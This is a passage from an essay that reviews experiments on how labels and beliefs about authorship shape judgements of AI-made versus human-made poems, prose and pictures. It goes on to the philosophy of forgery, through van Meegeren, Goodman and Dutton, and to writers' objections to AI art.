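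*The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026; first released in 2025) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) to get more variety. The book tells one dull anecdote 99 times, each in a different style, such as a sonnet, a dream or Cockney slang. In the anecdote, a man gets into an argument on a bus, and later a friend gives him advice about his coat. Haverals and Martin chose 30 versions from Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, rewrite the anecdote in the same 30 styles.

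They then showed 556 people pairs of passages, one from the book and one by GPT-4, and asked which better matched the style. One group saw no authors' names, a second saw the true labels, and a third saw the labels swapped, so that GPT-4's passage appeared under Queneau's name. The researchers gave the same task to 13 language models.

| Labels shown | People who chose the GPT-4 passage | AI judges that chose it |
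|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Without labels, people slightly preferred GPT-4's versions to those of a celebrated writer. True labels reduced the preference for GPT-4 by 7.5 percentage points, which removed its lead, while swapped labels increased it by 6.2 points. The researchers measure bias as the gap between the results with true and swapped labels, which is 13.7 points for people.

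Some of the human bias may come from respect for Queneau, whom the label named. People might also have favoured him over an unknown human author. Haverals and Martin tested language models with the plainer labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" and found the same pattern, but they did not run this test on people, so it is unclear how much Queneau's name contributed to the human bias.

People also resisted the label in one case where they could check the text against a rule. A lipogram is a text that avoids a particular letter, in this case *e*. Wright's translation never uses it, while GPT-4's attempt contains it nine times. When the labels were true, 12 of 31 people chose GPT-4's version, and when it carried Queneau's name, only 6 of 33 did. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that readers are less influenced by a name when they can see that a text has broken its own rule, though most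 fiction has no such rule.

The language models showed a much larger bias of 34.3 points. They have no jobs or social position to protect, so Haverals and Martin suggest that they learned the bias from human writing and from the human preferences used in their training. The models also gave short reasons for each choice, which the researchers had not asked people to do. One model, given the Cockney passage with true labels, credited Wright's heavy phonetic spelling with "deep commitment" to the accent, while another, given swapped labels, called the spelling "nearly incomprehensible".

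That reversal was fairly common. A second experiment, with 14 models, compared each model's explanations for the same two passages under true and swapped labels. When both explanations discussed whether a passage had followed the formal rules of its style, the argument switched to favour the other passage about 30% of the time, compared with 9% for arguments about clarity. These results don't prove that human critics reason in the same way, but they are another reason to be careful with words like "soulless" from a critic who already knows that a work is AI-made.

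### Why a lower rating is not yet a scandal

The ratings fell even though the words stayed the same, and even for stories good enough to win a competition, so taste in the strict sense, a response to the words alone, cannot explain these results. Taste can explain them only in a looser sense, in which part of what people enjoy in a story is the thought that a person wrote it. Flight's complaint that a model has no experience to express is a view of that kind, but someone who holds it can't say that better writing will remove the objection.

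The penalty is also a problem for the hidden-authorship explanation. Readers who saw the AI label knew about the AI before they started reading, and they still rated the story lower. Disclosure evidently doesn't get a machine's story the same reception as a person's, though a score of 4.69 out of 7 is still fairly favorable.

People's behaviour may change even less than their ratings. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) had 654 people assess a short story labelled as human or AI-generated, then asked how much money and work they would give to finish reading it. Johnson (2025) reports in *People say they prefer stories written by humans over AI-generated works* that participants would spend just as much time and money on the story labelled AI-generated as on the one labelled human. In one experiment by Raj and colleagues, people could give up a ten-cent bonus to read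 another piece, and the label had no significant effect on how many did.

An average drop of about 0.3 points doesn't easily explain boycotts and a thread with 90,000 likes, but a furious minority could produce a drop that size. If one reader in ten took off three points and the others took off nothing, the average would fall by 0.3. Some results point towards such a split. Li and colleagues found that raters often disagreed more about the same piece once they knew about the AI. In Todasco and Cesare's study, people who disliked AI were less willing to recommend the AI-labelled story, while those who liked AI showed little or no such reluctance. But a split as extreme as one in ten would have made the ratings much more spread out, and in Raj and colleagues' experiment on first-person and third-person prose, they were only slightly more spread out under the AI label. Mild disappointment among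 many readers fits those figures better.

The experiments also leave out most of what people get angry about in public. Participants earned a dollar or two for reading a page by a stranger. They had not bought the book or followed the author for years, and no other writer had lost a prize to the story. They learned about the AI at the start, whereas readers in a public exposure find out after they have admired the work, and may lose trust as well as any enjoyment. The researchers also didn't ask whether the author had cheated or whether the story should be withdrawn, and a reader could rate it 4 instead of 5 without believing either.

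## Pictures and poems judged without labels

Outside disclosure experiments, pictures and texts often have no reliable label, so people guess whether a person made them. Blind judgements can show whether people like unlabelled AI work and who they think made it.

### The AI Art Turing Test

In the autumn of 2024 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, posted 50 pictures and asked readers whether a human or an AI had made each one. People had made 24 of them, from fifteenth-century panel paintings to recent digital illustrations, and AI had generated the other 26. His post *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* reports that the 11,123 respondents had a median score of 60%, when guessing would give about 50%.

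Alexander made the test hard on purpose. He chose well-regarded human works but avoided anything that would reveal a human artist, such as legible text, tangled wrestling poses or the clean repetition of pop art. The AI pictures came from people who make AI art, and two hobbyists, Jack Galler and Ryan Wise, made 17 of the 26. He rejected AI pictures with garbled text or misshapen hands, and mostly avoided the familiar "house style" of the image generator DALL-E.

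The score therefore says little about how well people spot the AI pictures they usually meet, many of which have these faults. Alexander himself concludes only that most people struggle to identify AI art from subtle differences in style and quality. The journalist Max Read objects in his newsletter, Read Max, that the test set the AI images most like human art against the human art most like AI images. It also used image files in place of paintings. Ingres's *The Apotheosis of Homer* measures roughly 12 feet by 16 in the Louvre, but respondents saw it on a screen, and 60% of them thought it was AI-made. (Alexander had wondered whether the Greek lettering on its temple, which looks like gibberish in English, would mislead people.)

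The careful selection is less of a problem for testing whether people can like AI pictures, because it removes the obvious errors that critics found in Coca-Cola's films. When Alexander asked everyone to name a favourite, the two most popular pictures were AI-made, as were six of the top ten. The winner was Galler's Impressionist-style *Riverside Cafe*. Style explains some of this result, since most of the popular AI pictures were Impressionist. Without the Impressionist pictures, human works take the top two places and AI pictures take four of the top ten.

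Some people were better than others at spotting AI pictures. A friend of Alexander's who makes digital art as "Ilzo" identified several that Alexander thought were well disguised. One was *Ancient Gate*, a picture of a ruined gateway that he especially liked. She pointed out that its ornaments don't look like anything, even worn-down versions of something, and that discs that should match differ in size and colour. Professional artists scored 66% on average, and those who also hated AI art scored 68%. This supports the taste explanation, because some critics evidently notice faults that others miss, though even the artists who hated AI art were wrong about nearly a third of the pictures.

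### People think a human made their favourite

Alexander published the anonymised answers, and *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) used them to study how liking a picture relates to beliefs about its maker. Of the 9,152 people who named a favourite and also judged who made it, 76.6% thought it was human-made. Respondents who had chosen something else thought the same pictures were human-made 54.6% of the time.

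Some people call nearly everything human, and some pictures look human to nearly everyone. Chen and colleagues allow for both by estimating each person's general tendency to answer "human" and each picture's general tendency to get that answer. They then measure how far people depart from the expected answer when the picture is their favourite. In simplified form:

*chance of answering "human" = the person's usual tendency + an adjustment for the picture + an increase if it is the person's favourite*

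Suppose someone answers "human" half the time, and a particular picture gets that answer 10 percentage points more often than average. The expected chance that this person answers "human" for that picture is 60%. If the picture is their favourite, the chance rises by 22.1 points, to about 82%.

The increase appeared for all 50 pictures. It was about the same for AI-made favourites (21.8 points) as for human-made ones (22.4), so people were not just recognising great paintings. It was just as large among people who had seen none of the pictures before. A general liking for one style doesn't explain much of it. When Chen and colleagues compared each favourite only with pictures that the same people tended to call human, the increase was still about 20 points.

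Alexander had also asked respondents to rate AI art on a purely artistic level, leaving aside social questions such as plagiarism. The table compares three of the five groups.

| | Most negative about AI art | Neutral | Most positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite was AI-made | 47% | 55% | 60% |
| Thought their favourite was human-made | 88% | 78% | 64% |
| Thought so, among those whose favourite was AI-made | 80% | 69% | 56% |

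Among the people who most disliked AI art, 47% chose an AI-made picture as their favourite. Picking at random would have given 52%, so their dislike had little effect on their choice. Yet they were the most accurate of the five groups at telling AI pictures from human-made ones. The AI pictures they chose tended to look human-made to other people too. Even when judging the same picture, they were 8.9 percentage points more likely than the group most positive about AI art to think a person had made it.

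People can therefore dislike AI art as a category and still love a particular AI picture, as long as they think a human made it. These reactions can be consistent. Alexander suggests that people may be tired of seeing so many bad, similar-looking AI images, which his test left out. But the results count against the strongest form of the taste explanation, in which anyone who cares about art can see that an AI picture is lifeless. Only 12% of the most negative group chose a favourite that they believed was AI-made, although respondents as a whole called nearly half the pictures AI. Their choice of favourites was much more closely related to whether they believed a picture was AI-made than to whether it actually was.

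The respondents were readers of one blog who volunteered for the test, so they were probably more interested in AI than most people. They also gave their opinion of AI art after looking at the pictures, so the pictures may have influenced their answers.

### Four explanations for the link

Chen and colleagues consider four ways that liking a work could be linked to believing a person made it. One is that the belief makes people enjoy the work more. The disclosure penalty would then apply even without a label, because viewers would mark a picture down as soon as they suspected AI. If so, the link should be strongest among people who dislike AI art. It was 24.8 points in the group most negative about AI art and 16.6 in the most positive.

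A 2026 New York Times quiz by Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson asked readers which of two passages they thought was better written. More than 86,000 people took part, and 54% preferred the AI text. In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* (Read Max), Max Read argues that people first guess from the style which passage is human and then prefer that one, so the quiz mostly measures their ideas about what AI writing sounds like. FlowingData (2026) adds that short, isolated passages don't test whether a writer can stay coherent over a longer piece.

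People may also infer authorship from their enjoyment, reasoning that a picture that moves them must have been made by a human. Chen and colleagues call this the "beauty-is-human" inference. It would explain why the link holds even among people who rate AI art highly. When respondents explained their answers with words such as "beauty", "soul" or "meaning", they had usually judged the picture human-made, though fewer than 2% of the explanations used such words.

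Something in the picture, such as an impression of intention, may also raise both the liking and the belief that a human made it. Or people may want their answers to agree, so that someone who has called a picture human feels more comfortable naming it as a favourite. In an earlier experiment with 65 people, Chamberlain and colleagues randomly varied whether participants rated images before or after judging who had made them. The link appeared in either order, as it would if people wanted to be consistent.

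Chen and colleagues propose a way to test whether people take their enjoyment of a work as evidence that a human made it, or enjoy it more because they already believe that. They suggest changing how people feel while keeping the work the same. Researchers could, for example, play pleasant music to people looking at a picture and remind only some of them that the music might be lifting their mood. Earlier research found that a good mood makes people more satisfied with life, unless someone points out where the mood came from. If people treat their enjoyment as evidence of a human maker, the reminder should weaken the link between liking and believed authorship, but it should change little if the belief causes the enjoyment. A control group would need to hear an equally distracting message, in case the reminder affects attention or beliefs about the maker in some other way.

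### ChatGPT's poems and famous poets'

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery had found a similar pattern in poetry in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024). They took five poems by each of ten well-known poets, from Chaucer to the contemporary poet Dorothea Lasky. They asked ChatGPT 3.5 for short poems in each poet's style and kept the first five, regardless of quality.

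In the first experiment described in Nature Asia's press release *Poems generated by AI are preferred to poems written by humans*, 1,634 people each read five real poems by one poet and five AI imitations. They correctly identified whether a poem was by a human or AI 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The five poems they were least likely to call human were all by real poets.

In the second experiment, another 696 people rated ten of the poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty, rhythm and originality. Porter and Machery told one group that the poems were by people and another that they were by AI, and the AI label lowered the ratings. They told a third group nothing about who wrote them. On a scale from 1 to 7, this group rated the AI poems 5.30 on average for overall quality and the human poems 4.18.

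Chen and colleagues reanalysed answers from the third group, who rated each poem before guessing who wrote it. For each extra point a reader gave a poem for quality, the chance that they judged it human was 11.5 percentage points higher. The increase was almost the same for AI and human poems. Because the poems readers liked more were usually ChatGPT's, liking was a misleading guide to authorship for these ten poems.

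Readers rated poems 0.89 points higher when they believed a human, rather than AI, had written them. Porter and Machery's labels produced a gap of 0.81 points. The gaps are similar, so a reader's own guess may work much like a label, but readers might also have guessed "human" because they liked the poem.

Porter and Machery think the AI poems did well because they were easier to understand. In the first experiment, readers explaining their guesses used phrases like "doesn't make sense" 144 times about human poems and 29 times about AI ones. The researchers suggest that readers expected to prefer human poetry, liked the AI poems more because they were clearer, and took that preference as a sign of a human author.

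The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, agrees with that explanation but disputes the paper's title. Nearly all of ChatGPT's poems used four-line stanzas or another simple form, usually with the same one or two rhyme schemes. He shows that a rule based on these patterns correctly classifies about 88% of the poems. He thinks readers would have done very well if they had first seen five examples of each kind. About 90% of the participants read poetry a few times a year or less, though those with more experience did no better.

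Davis also thinks a preference for a cheerful, shallow poem can be reasonable. The real poems were difficult, and he suspects Kipling, Robert Frost or Dorothy Parker would have been more popular. Readers misjudged unsigned poems long before AI. In the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards gave students thirteen poems without the poets' names. They praised a sentimental ballad. One student wrote of a John Donne sonnet, "I can find no other reaction except disgust."

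Read thinks both tests show that people love kitsch. He calls *Riverside Cafe* "art for a dentist's office" and finds the Walt Whitman imitation, which had the highest quality rating of any poem, cloying and sentimental. His view keeps the taste explanation by attributing the results to the audience's poor taste. If he is right, people with more training should reject AI work even when it is unlabeled.

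### Trained writers as judges

For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing, to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of celebrated authors such as Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. Language models did the same task, working from the same descriptions of what should happen in each passage.

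The researchers prompted GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with a description of an author's style and 20 sample passages. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they changed the model itself by training it further. They made a separate version for each of 30 living authors, using that author's complete works except the original of the passage the model would have to write.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of passages, one by a human and one by an AI, without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work. The table shows how often each group thought the AI passage was better written. The figures for prompted models are approximate, calculated from the published odds ratios.

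| | Prompted models | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | about 27% | 58% |
| General readers | about 57% | 70% |

The trained writers strongly disliked the prompted prose even though they judged it without labels, which is good evidence for the taste explanation. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) analysed the reasons judges gave. Writers discussed narrative voice, imagery and how well a passage conveyed a character's inner life, and criticised writing that explained too much. General readers more often praised prose that flowed or was easy to follow. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for them.

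But fine-tuning reversed the writers' preference. It removed many of the clichés that had put them off, along with most of the signs of AI that software could detect. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI-generated but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The trained readers had noticed real faults, but these came from prompting, and better technique removed them, as it had removed the faults in Coca-Cola's trucks.

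The improvement also strengthens the objections about consent and livelihood. The models wrote better after training on the complete works of the authors they were imitating, which typically cost only $81 per author. The researchers bought the books but say they do not advocate training models on copyrighted books.

The passages were very short, and the descriptions supplied the events, so neither the writers nor the models had to invent a plot or sustain one. The human passages were also imitations, so the experiment doesn't show that readers would prefer a fine-tuned model to Han Kang herself.

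*AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and much longer texts, though the models only had to translate. Fifteen avid readers compared published English translations of recent novels with AI versions, reading about 8,000 words of each. They preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 comparisons, which could easily be chance. When they compared the same texts in short sections side by side, they chose the human version 522 times out of 772. This much clearer result shows that human translators still had an advantage in quality. Yet the readers couldn't reliably tell which version was which. They identified the AI translation in only 17 of 30 attempts, and again tended to prefer the version they believed was human.

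### What the writers said when they found out

Some weeks after the prose experiment, Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the 28 writers. They had sent each writer 15 pairs of passages in which a judge had preferred the AI passage. The writer had written the human passage in ten pairs and had been the judge in the other five. The writers could see their own written praise for the AI passages in those five pairs, so they could not claim to have disliked them from the start.

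One judge said she was "pretty horrified" and had thought she was better at recognising AI writing. Another felt worse about choosing the AI herself than about other judges choosing it, because "you want to always be picking the person". Some wondered whether they had rewarded smoothness over originality. Others said that writing mattered because of the process, intention and human experience behind it. One argued that publishers should disclose AI use because people buy a book expecting "another mind at work on the other side".

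These writers had praised the prose they were reacting to, so its quality cannot fully explain their distress. Concealment cannot fully explain it either, because nearly all of them were also worried about their careers, and they had just read ten examples of a judge preferring a machine's work to their own.

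## Van Meegeren's forged Vermeers: does the maker matter to the work?

Art experts suffered a similar embarrassment after the Second World War, when the Dutch painter Han van Meegeren confessed that he had painted several of the Vermeers they admired. Philosophers have argued ever since about whether the discovery should have changed anyone's opinion of the pictures. The same question arises when readers admire a story and then learn that a model wrote it.

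### The forger and his critics

Han van Meegeren tried to make a career as a painter in the Netherlands after the First World War, but the critics thought little of him. John Richardson, in a 1950 review republished by the New Statesman (2021), agreed, calling van Meegeren's own work "abominably slick and vulgar". Van Meegeren decided to get even with the critics by forging a picture by Johannes Vermeer, the seventeenth-century painter from Delft. According to the philosopher Denis Dutton's *Artistic Crimes* (1979), he planned to wait for the critics to praise the picture and then announce that he had painted it. They would then have to admit that they could be fooled or else rank him with Vermeer.

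Van Meegeren collected old canvases, crushed his own lapis lazuli for pigment and used badger-hair brushes so that no modern bristle in the paint would give him away. He also worked out how to make the surface crack convincingly. In 1937 the art historian Abraham Bredius called the result, *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus*, "the masterpiece of Johannes Vermeer of Delft". It sold for the equivalent of £52,000, and van Meegeren put off announcing that he had painted it. He went on to paint more than a dozen fakes and made about £600,000.

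One of van Meegeren's forged Vermeers reached the collection of the Nazi leader Hermann Göring. After the war the Dutch authorities arrested van Meegeren for selling a national treasure to the enemy, and he said in his defence that he had painted it himself. According to Essential Vermeer, a website about the painter, he said that disappointment had driven him "to prove my worth as a painter". Some critics refused to believe him, but tests on the lead and radium in the paint later confirmed his story.

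People now saw the same paintings differently. The connoisseur Bernard Berenson thought that once someone says the word "forgery", we "actually see the object as less and less beautiful" (quoted in The Art Newspaper, 2006). The journalist Godfried Bomans, who supported van Meegeren, joked that the Vermeers were fine and the experts were the fakes.

It isn't obvious whether the early praise or the later contempt was mistaken. Dutton thinks *Emmaus* was a plausible Vermeer, but he calls some of the later forgeries "poor van Meegerens and execrable Vermeers" and wonders how they fooled anybody. Vermeer's name had probably inflated the praise for those pictures, and the contempt was a correction. AI writing doesn't always fit that pattern, since Haverals and Martin's readers slightly preferred GPT-4's passages even with no name attached.

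### Can a difference nobody sees matter?

The philosopher Alfred Lessing and the writer Arthur Koestler both argued in the 1960s that forgery makes no aesthetic difference. In their view, a picture's beauty depends on how it looks, which a forger's confession does not change. The forger still commits fraud, and a fake Vermeer is still worth less money. Koestler thought a person was confused at best and a snob at worst if he paid a fortune for an original Picasso drawing but had no interest in a reproduction he could not tell from it.

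If they are right, a prize jury that admired an AI-written story should still admire it after the author confesses. The jury could take the prize back because the author broke a rule or lied, but not because of the story's quality. This is the strict form of the taste explanation, applied to how people ought to judge. The disclosure penalty can't refute it, because Lessing could reply that readers who mark a story down for its label are making the same mistake as Koestler's snob.

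In *Arte y autenticidad*, a Spanish translation of a chapter from his *Languages of Art* (1968), Nelson Goodman imagines Rembrandt's *Lucretia* hanging beside a copy so good that he can't tell them apart. X-rays and documents establish which is which. Goodman argues that this knowledge already makes an aesthetic difference to him, even though he can't see a difference, because what people can see depends partly on practice. Identical twins look the same to strangers, but someone who keeps hearing which twin is Joe and which is Jim eventually learns to tell them apart.

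Knowing that one picture is a copy therefore gives the viewer evidence that there may be a difference he can learn to see. It also makes looking at the pictures now a form of training and changes how he looks, since he will compare them and search for differences. Goodman does not conclude that the original is better, and he points out that Rembrandt's copy of a picture by his teacher, Pieter Lastman, might well be better than Lastman's.

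He uses the same idea to explain how van Meegeren fooled the experts even though an ordinary visitor can now spot his fakes. The experts had to decide whether one unfamiliar picture looked enough like the known Vermeers. Each fake they accepted became one of the pictures they used to judge the next, so their idea of a Vermeer drifted towards van Meegeren's work. After he confessed, people could compare the fakes as a group with the real Vermeers, and the differences became plain.

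The argument has to change slightly for literature, because Goodman holds that nobody can forge Thomas Gray's *Elegy* the way someone can forge *Lucretia*. Every correctly spelled copy of the poem is the poem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* (2005) explains that he even applied this to Pierre Menard, the Jorge Luis Borges character who sets out to write *Don Quixote* again, word for word. In Goodman's view, Menard has produced another copy of Cervantes's book. But someone can still lie about who wrote a text, and Goodman's point about learning to recognise an artist's work does not depend on a copy existing.

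Goodman's argument implies that passing off an AI story as human does harm even if nobody ever finds out. Editors and readers learn what human writing is like from examples they believe are human. AI stories published in magazines and anthologies under people's names join those examples, just as the fake Vermeers joined the examples of Vermeer's work. Readers who know which stories are AI-written can train themselves to notice the difference, as the digital artist Ilzo had evidently done with pictures. They may not always succeed, since fine-tuning removed most of the signs that software could detect. But Goodman's argument requires only that they might learn to, and he thinks nobody could prove that a difference will stay invisible.

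In *Goodman and Cavell on fakes*, Allesøe (2018) raises an objection from an earlier critic, who asked why we should call this difference aesthetic. Sorting Vermeers from van Meegerens is a job for an archivist, who could do it perfectly without caring whether any of the pictures were good. The objection matters even more for AI writing. Goodman's argument gives readers a reason to want AI writing labelled, but no reason to think less of a labelled story. An author who disclosed the use of AI a year after publication would also undo much of the harm, but most of the anger would probably remain.

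### Dutton's answer: a false achievement

Dutton begins with the example of Smith, who hears a new recording of Liszt's *Transcendental Etudes* and is dazzled by the pianist's speed and accuracy. Jones then tells him that the pianist played at practice tempo and the engineers sped up the recording. Smith loses his enthusiasm, although the sound is the same. Dutton thinks Smith is right to be disappointed, because nobody had played the music the way Smith thought the pianist had.

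Dutton argues that every work of art is a performance in this sense, even a painting or poem whose maker we never see at work. In Schubert's song "Erlkönig", we hear attractive sounds but also how Schubert dealt with the problems of Goethe's poem, such as giving music to three different voices. To judge whether an artist succeeded, we need some idea of what the artist was doing and how hard it was. Dutton calls a forgery's main fault "misrepresentation of achievement", and the wrong name on the canvas matters because it gives us a false idea of what the artist achieved.

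He supports this with an example from the philosopher John Dewey, who imagined people enjoying an object they took for a primitive artefact and then learning that it was an accident of nature. Dutton says they could still call it jagged or even graceful, but it would no longer make sense to call it witty or economical, because we use those words to credit a maker.

On this view, someone who praises an AI story whose origin was hidden has made Smith's mistake. A reader may admire the writer for holding back a painful fact until the last page, when no writer decided to do so. Dutton would not call the story worthless. He thinks it is philistine to reject a picture just because it is forged, and equally philistine to say that only the surface counts. He calls van Meegeren's achievement "far from negligible", once we describe it correctly as imitating seventeenth-century painting in the twentieth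 century. The person who prompted a model and chose among its drafts has also done something, and readers could judge that if they knew about it.

If Dutton is right, taste and deception are compatible explanations, even when the work is good and its use of AI was hidden. A reader's judgement of a story's quality already includes a belief about what its author did, so a lie about the author undermines that judgement as well as the reader's trust. For Dutton, a critic who thinks less of the story after the exposure has a reason that concerns the work, because the achievement is different even though the text is the same. On this view, early praise from readers who assumed a human author is good evidence about the prose but poor evidence about the achievement.

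Learning who made a work justifies some changes of mind but not others. A critic can fairly withdraw words such as "brave", "honest" or "restrained" after an exposure, since they describe an author. But a critic who called the sentences clear and musical has no such reason to call them clumsy afterwards. One way to check public reactions is therefore to compare what people said about the surface of a work before and after they knew who made it.

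The experiments only partly support Dutton. He says that a work "is no longer the same object" when someone has radically misrepresented its achievement, which suggests a large change. Yet the average disclosure penalty was small, and Todasco and Cesare's readers enjoyed a story almost as much when they thought it had taken far less effort. Dutton could answer that a story that short is a small achievement whoever wrote it. He also distinguishes enjoying a work from admiring it, and a question about enjoyment may not measure admiration.

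Dutton's theory also leaves some of the anger unexplained. Coca-Cola said openly that AI had made its films, so it had not misrepresented the achievement. The theory does allow people to find such films unimpressive, perhaps because they were too easy to make. Dutton quotes another philosopher, Kendall Walton, who said that if God is all-powerful, making the Grand Canyon was hardly an achievement, because "the result is too easy to be impressive". But this doesn't explain why people would call for a boycott.

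### What people value in an original

Dutton was making a claim about the concept of art. The psychologists George Newman and Paul Bloom tested whether ordinary people value art the way he describes. Their paper, *Art and authenticity* (2012), cites him, according to the British artists' organisation a-n. It reports five experiments comparing two possible reasons why people prefer originals to identical duplicates. One is performance, meaning that people value the creative act behind the object. The other is contagion, the feeling that an object keeps something of a person who touched it, which may be why fans buy a pop star's old jacket.

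*The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork* (Jarrett, 2012) describes an experiment in which 180 people estimated the value of two similar paintings of a covered bridge. Half were told that two artists had painted the same scene by coincidence, and they gave the pictures similar values. The other half were told that one artist had copied the other, and they valued the copy much lower and the first painting higher. Scarcity can't explain the difference, since both groups knew that only one of each picture existed. People valued the copy less because the copyist had done less.

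In the other experiment, 256 people read about a sculptor making a bronze or a craftsman making furniture. Some read that the maker worked by hand, and others read that machinery did much of the work. People valued the bronze much more highly when the sculptor had worked by hand, but handwork made far less difference to how they valued the furniture.

This second result is closer to the case of AI because the participants knew about the machinery. They still thought less of the sculpture, which suggests that people would value AI art less even if it were honestly labeled. *The mind in the object* (Kreuzbauer, King and Basu, 2015) offers a possible reason. It found over six studies that people value an expressive object according to how much control they think its creator had over the expression. Someone who types a prompt and waits has less control over each sentence than someone who writes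 it.

Contagion is harder to apply to writing, because a paperback's author never touched the reader's copy. If AI novels become common, though, contagion might still raise the price of manuscripts and signed editions. Claire Benn, a philosopher of technology, expects interest in them to revive. In a 2023 round table by Avdeeff, Benn and colleagues on the blog Aesthetics for Birds, she suggests that some writers may go back to typewriters.

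These cases were imaginary, and participants assigned values, so some may have been guessing what a buyer would pay. People looking at actual pictures may care less about whether a work is genuine. A later University of Vienna study, *How are real artworks and reproductions judged?*, tried to explain why research had found so little evidence that viewers rate genuine works above reproductions.

### Ghostwriters, studio assistants and pseudonyms

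People who defend undisclosed AI use can point out that the arts have long tolerated false or incomplete credits. Politicians and athletes publish ghostwritten memoirs. Allesøe notes that Rembrandt signed works by his pupils, and Goodman mentions that Hans Holbein usually drew his woodcuts and left Lützelburger to carve the blocks. Mary Ann Evans published *Middlemarch* as George Eliot. If none of this is a scandal, it seems inconsistent to treat a novelist's undisclosed use of Claude as one.

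Dutton observes that we would not need to radically reappraise some of Keats's stanzas if they turned out to be by Shelley, because the achievement would be of the same kind. George Eliot's pseudonym gave readers the wrong name, but they were right that one novelist had imagined Dorothea Brooke and written every page about her. A pen name on an AI-written novel misleads readers about how the book was written. An artist can also deceive an audience about work that is entirely his own. Dutton imagines a musician who announces an improvisation and then plays a piece he had carefully prepared.

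Studio assistants are acceptable mainly because of convention. A buyer who knows that a workshop produces pictures under the master's direction doesn't assume the master painted every sleeve. When people do assume this, the assistant's involvement matters a great deal, as museums find when scholars reassign a Rembrandt to a pupil. Writers also have open versions of this arrangement. In the podcast episode *The Art of Co-Authoring with Janci Patterson and Peter Orullian* (Sanderson and Wells, 2025), the fantasy novelist Brandon Sanderson discusses books he has worked on with other writers, who are credited by name.

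Ghostwriting is the best comparison for someone defending concealed AI use, because the public credit is misleading. But readers of a footballer's memoir mostly want to read about his life, and many assume he had help with the prose. They would be much less forgiving if a poet or literary novelist had secretly hired a ghostwriter. In the round table, Benn imagines Taylor Swift's fans discovering that another person wrote her lyrics, and she predicts that they would stop listening "in droves", even though the songs would sound the same. She may be wrong about the fans, but the example shows that tolerance for ghostwriters depends on what the audience thinks it is getting. Where people expect the author's own words, concealing a ghostwriter deceives them in much the same way as concealing the use of a model.

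Ghostwriting and concealed AI use both involve false credit, but the comparison fails because a ghostwriter is a person who chose the words, agreed to stay anonymous and took a fee. When the truth comes out, readers can transfer their admiration to the ghostwriter. With AI-written passages, they can admire the person who chose and arranged them, but nobody wrote the sentences in the way they had imagined. The writers whose books trained the model also contributed, usually without agreeing to it. So a person could accept ghostwriters and reject concealed AI without contradiction, but their reason would have to include something besides honesty.

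The defence would become stronger if conventions changed. If most readers assumed that novelists use models, a novelist who didn't mention using one would no longer mislead them, just as a footballer doesn't mislead readers by leaving his ghostwriter's name off his memoir. That has not happened yet, or many book readers in YouGov's survey would hardly have asked to be told about AI use in advance.

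### Sanderson and the value of making it oneself

Brandon Sanderson objects for a different reason, which would apply even if AI novels were superb and all labeled on the cover. He gave it in a talk at his company's annual convention in late 2025, published as *The Hidden Cost of AI Art* (2026). He opens with the film critic Roger Ebert, who declared in 2010 that video games can never be art. Sanderson profoundly disagrees, so he knows that a confident ruling about a new art form can look wrong later.

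Sanderson then tests his dislike of AI art by setting aside the usual reasons for it. The computer scientist and author Cal Newport quotes him at length in *Brandon Sanderson vs. AI Art*. Sanderson is concerned about AI's use of resources and its training on copyrighted books, but he would still have a problem with AI art if it needed fewer resources and hadn't been trained on those books. He also doesn't object every time a machine replaces a person. He respects John Henry, who races a steam drill through a mountain and dies in the American folk tale, but he is happy to drive through tunnels that machines dug.

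The remaining argument is about how the work affects the person who does it. Sanderson wrote several novels that failed before he sold one, and he values them for what he learned and for the satisfaction of finishing. In his view, having a model write the book "looks at art only as a product". *You Are Still The Art*, a reply by Professor Synapse on Substack, sums up his view by comparing the finished book to a receipt or a diploma, because it is proof that the writer has become more skilled.

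Sanderson's argument is persuasive as advice to a young writer. It is weaker as a complaint against someone else's book, because readers receive the book, not the author's education. A celebrity who hires a ghostwriter misses the same education, and we may regret that without feeling wronged. The argument also has less force against writers who use AI for a task they have already mastered, or who work just as hard with it and learn something different. It does explain why disclosure wouldn't satisfy him, since disclosing the use of AI doesn't give the writer the practice they missed.

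Newport thinks of art as communication, in which a writer uses the page to pass a complex state of mind to a reader. He finds it absurd to read a novel by a language model because there is no mind at the other end. One of Chakrabarty and Dhillon's writers said something similar about buying a book. His view makes it especially bad to pass off AI writing as human, since the reader believes the communication is taking place. Newport's argument is weaker when a person has planned the story, rejected forty of the model's versions of a scene and kept the one that expressed what they meant.

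### AI as another instrument

Melissa Avdeeff, who studies popular music and technology at the University of Stirling, defends music made with AI in a round table with colleagues. She writes that critics called the drum machine, the synthesizer and autotune inauthentic, and some wanted them banned, before musicians made all three ordinary. She expects AI to become ordinary too. Her example is "Heart on My Sleeve", a 2023 track by an anonymous musician called Ghostwriter. He made the beats and recorded a vocal, then used AI to turn it into the voices of Drake and The Weeknd. Many listeners commented that the track was better than Drake's own songs. Avdeeff asks why it should matter to people how someone made the music if they enjoy it and respond to it.

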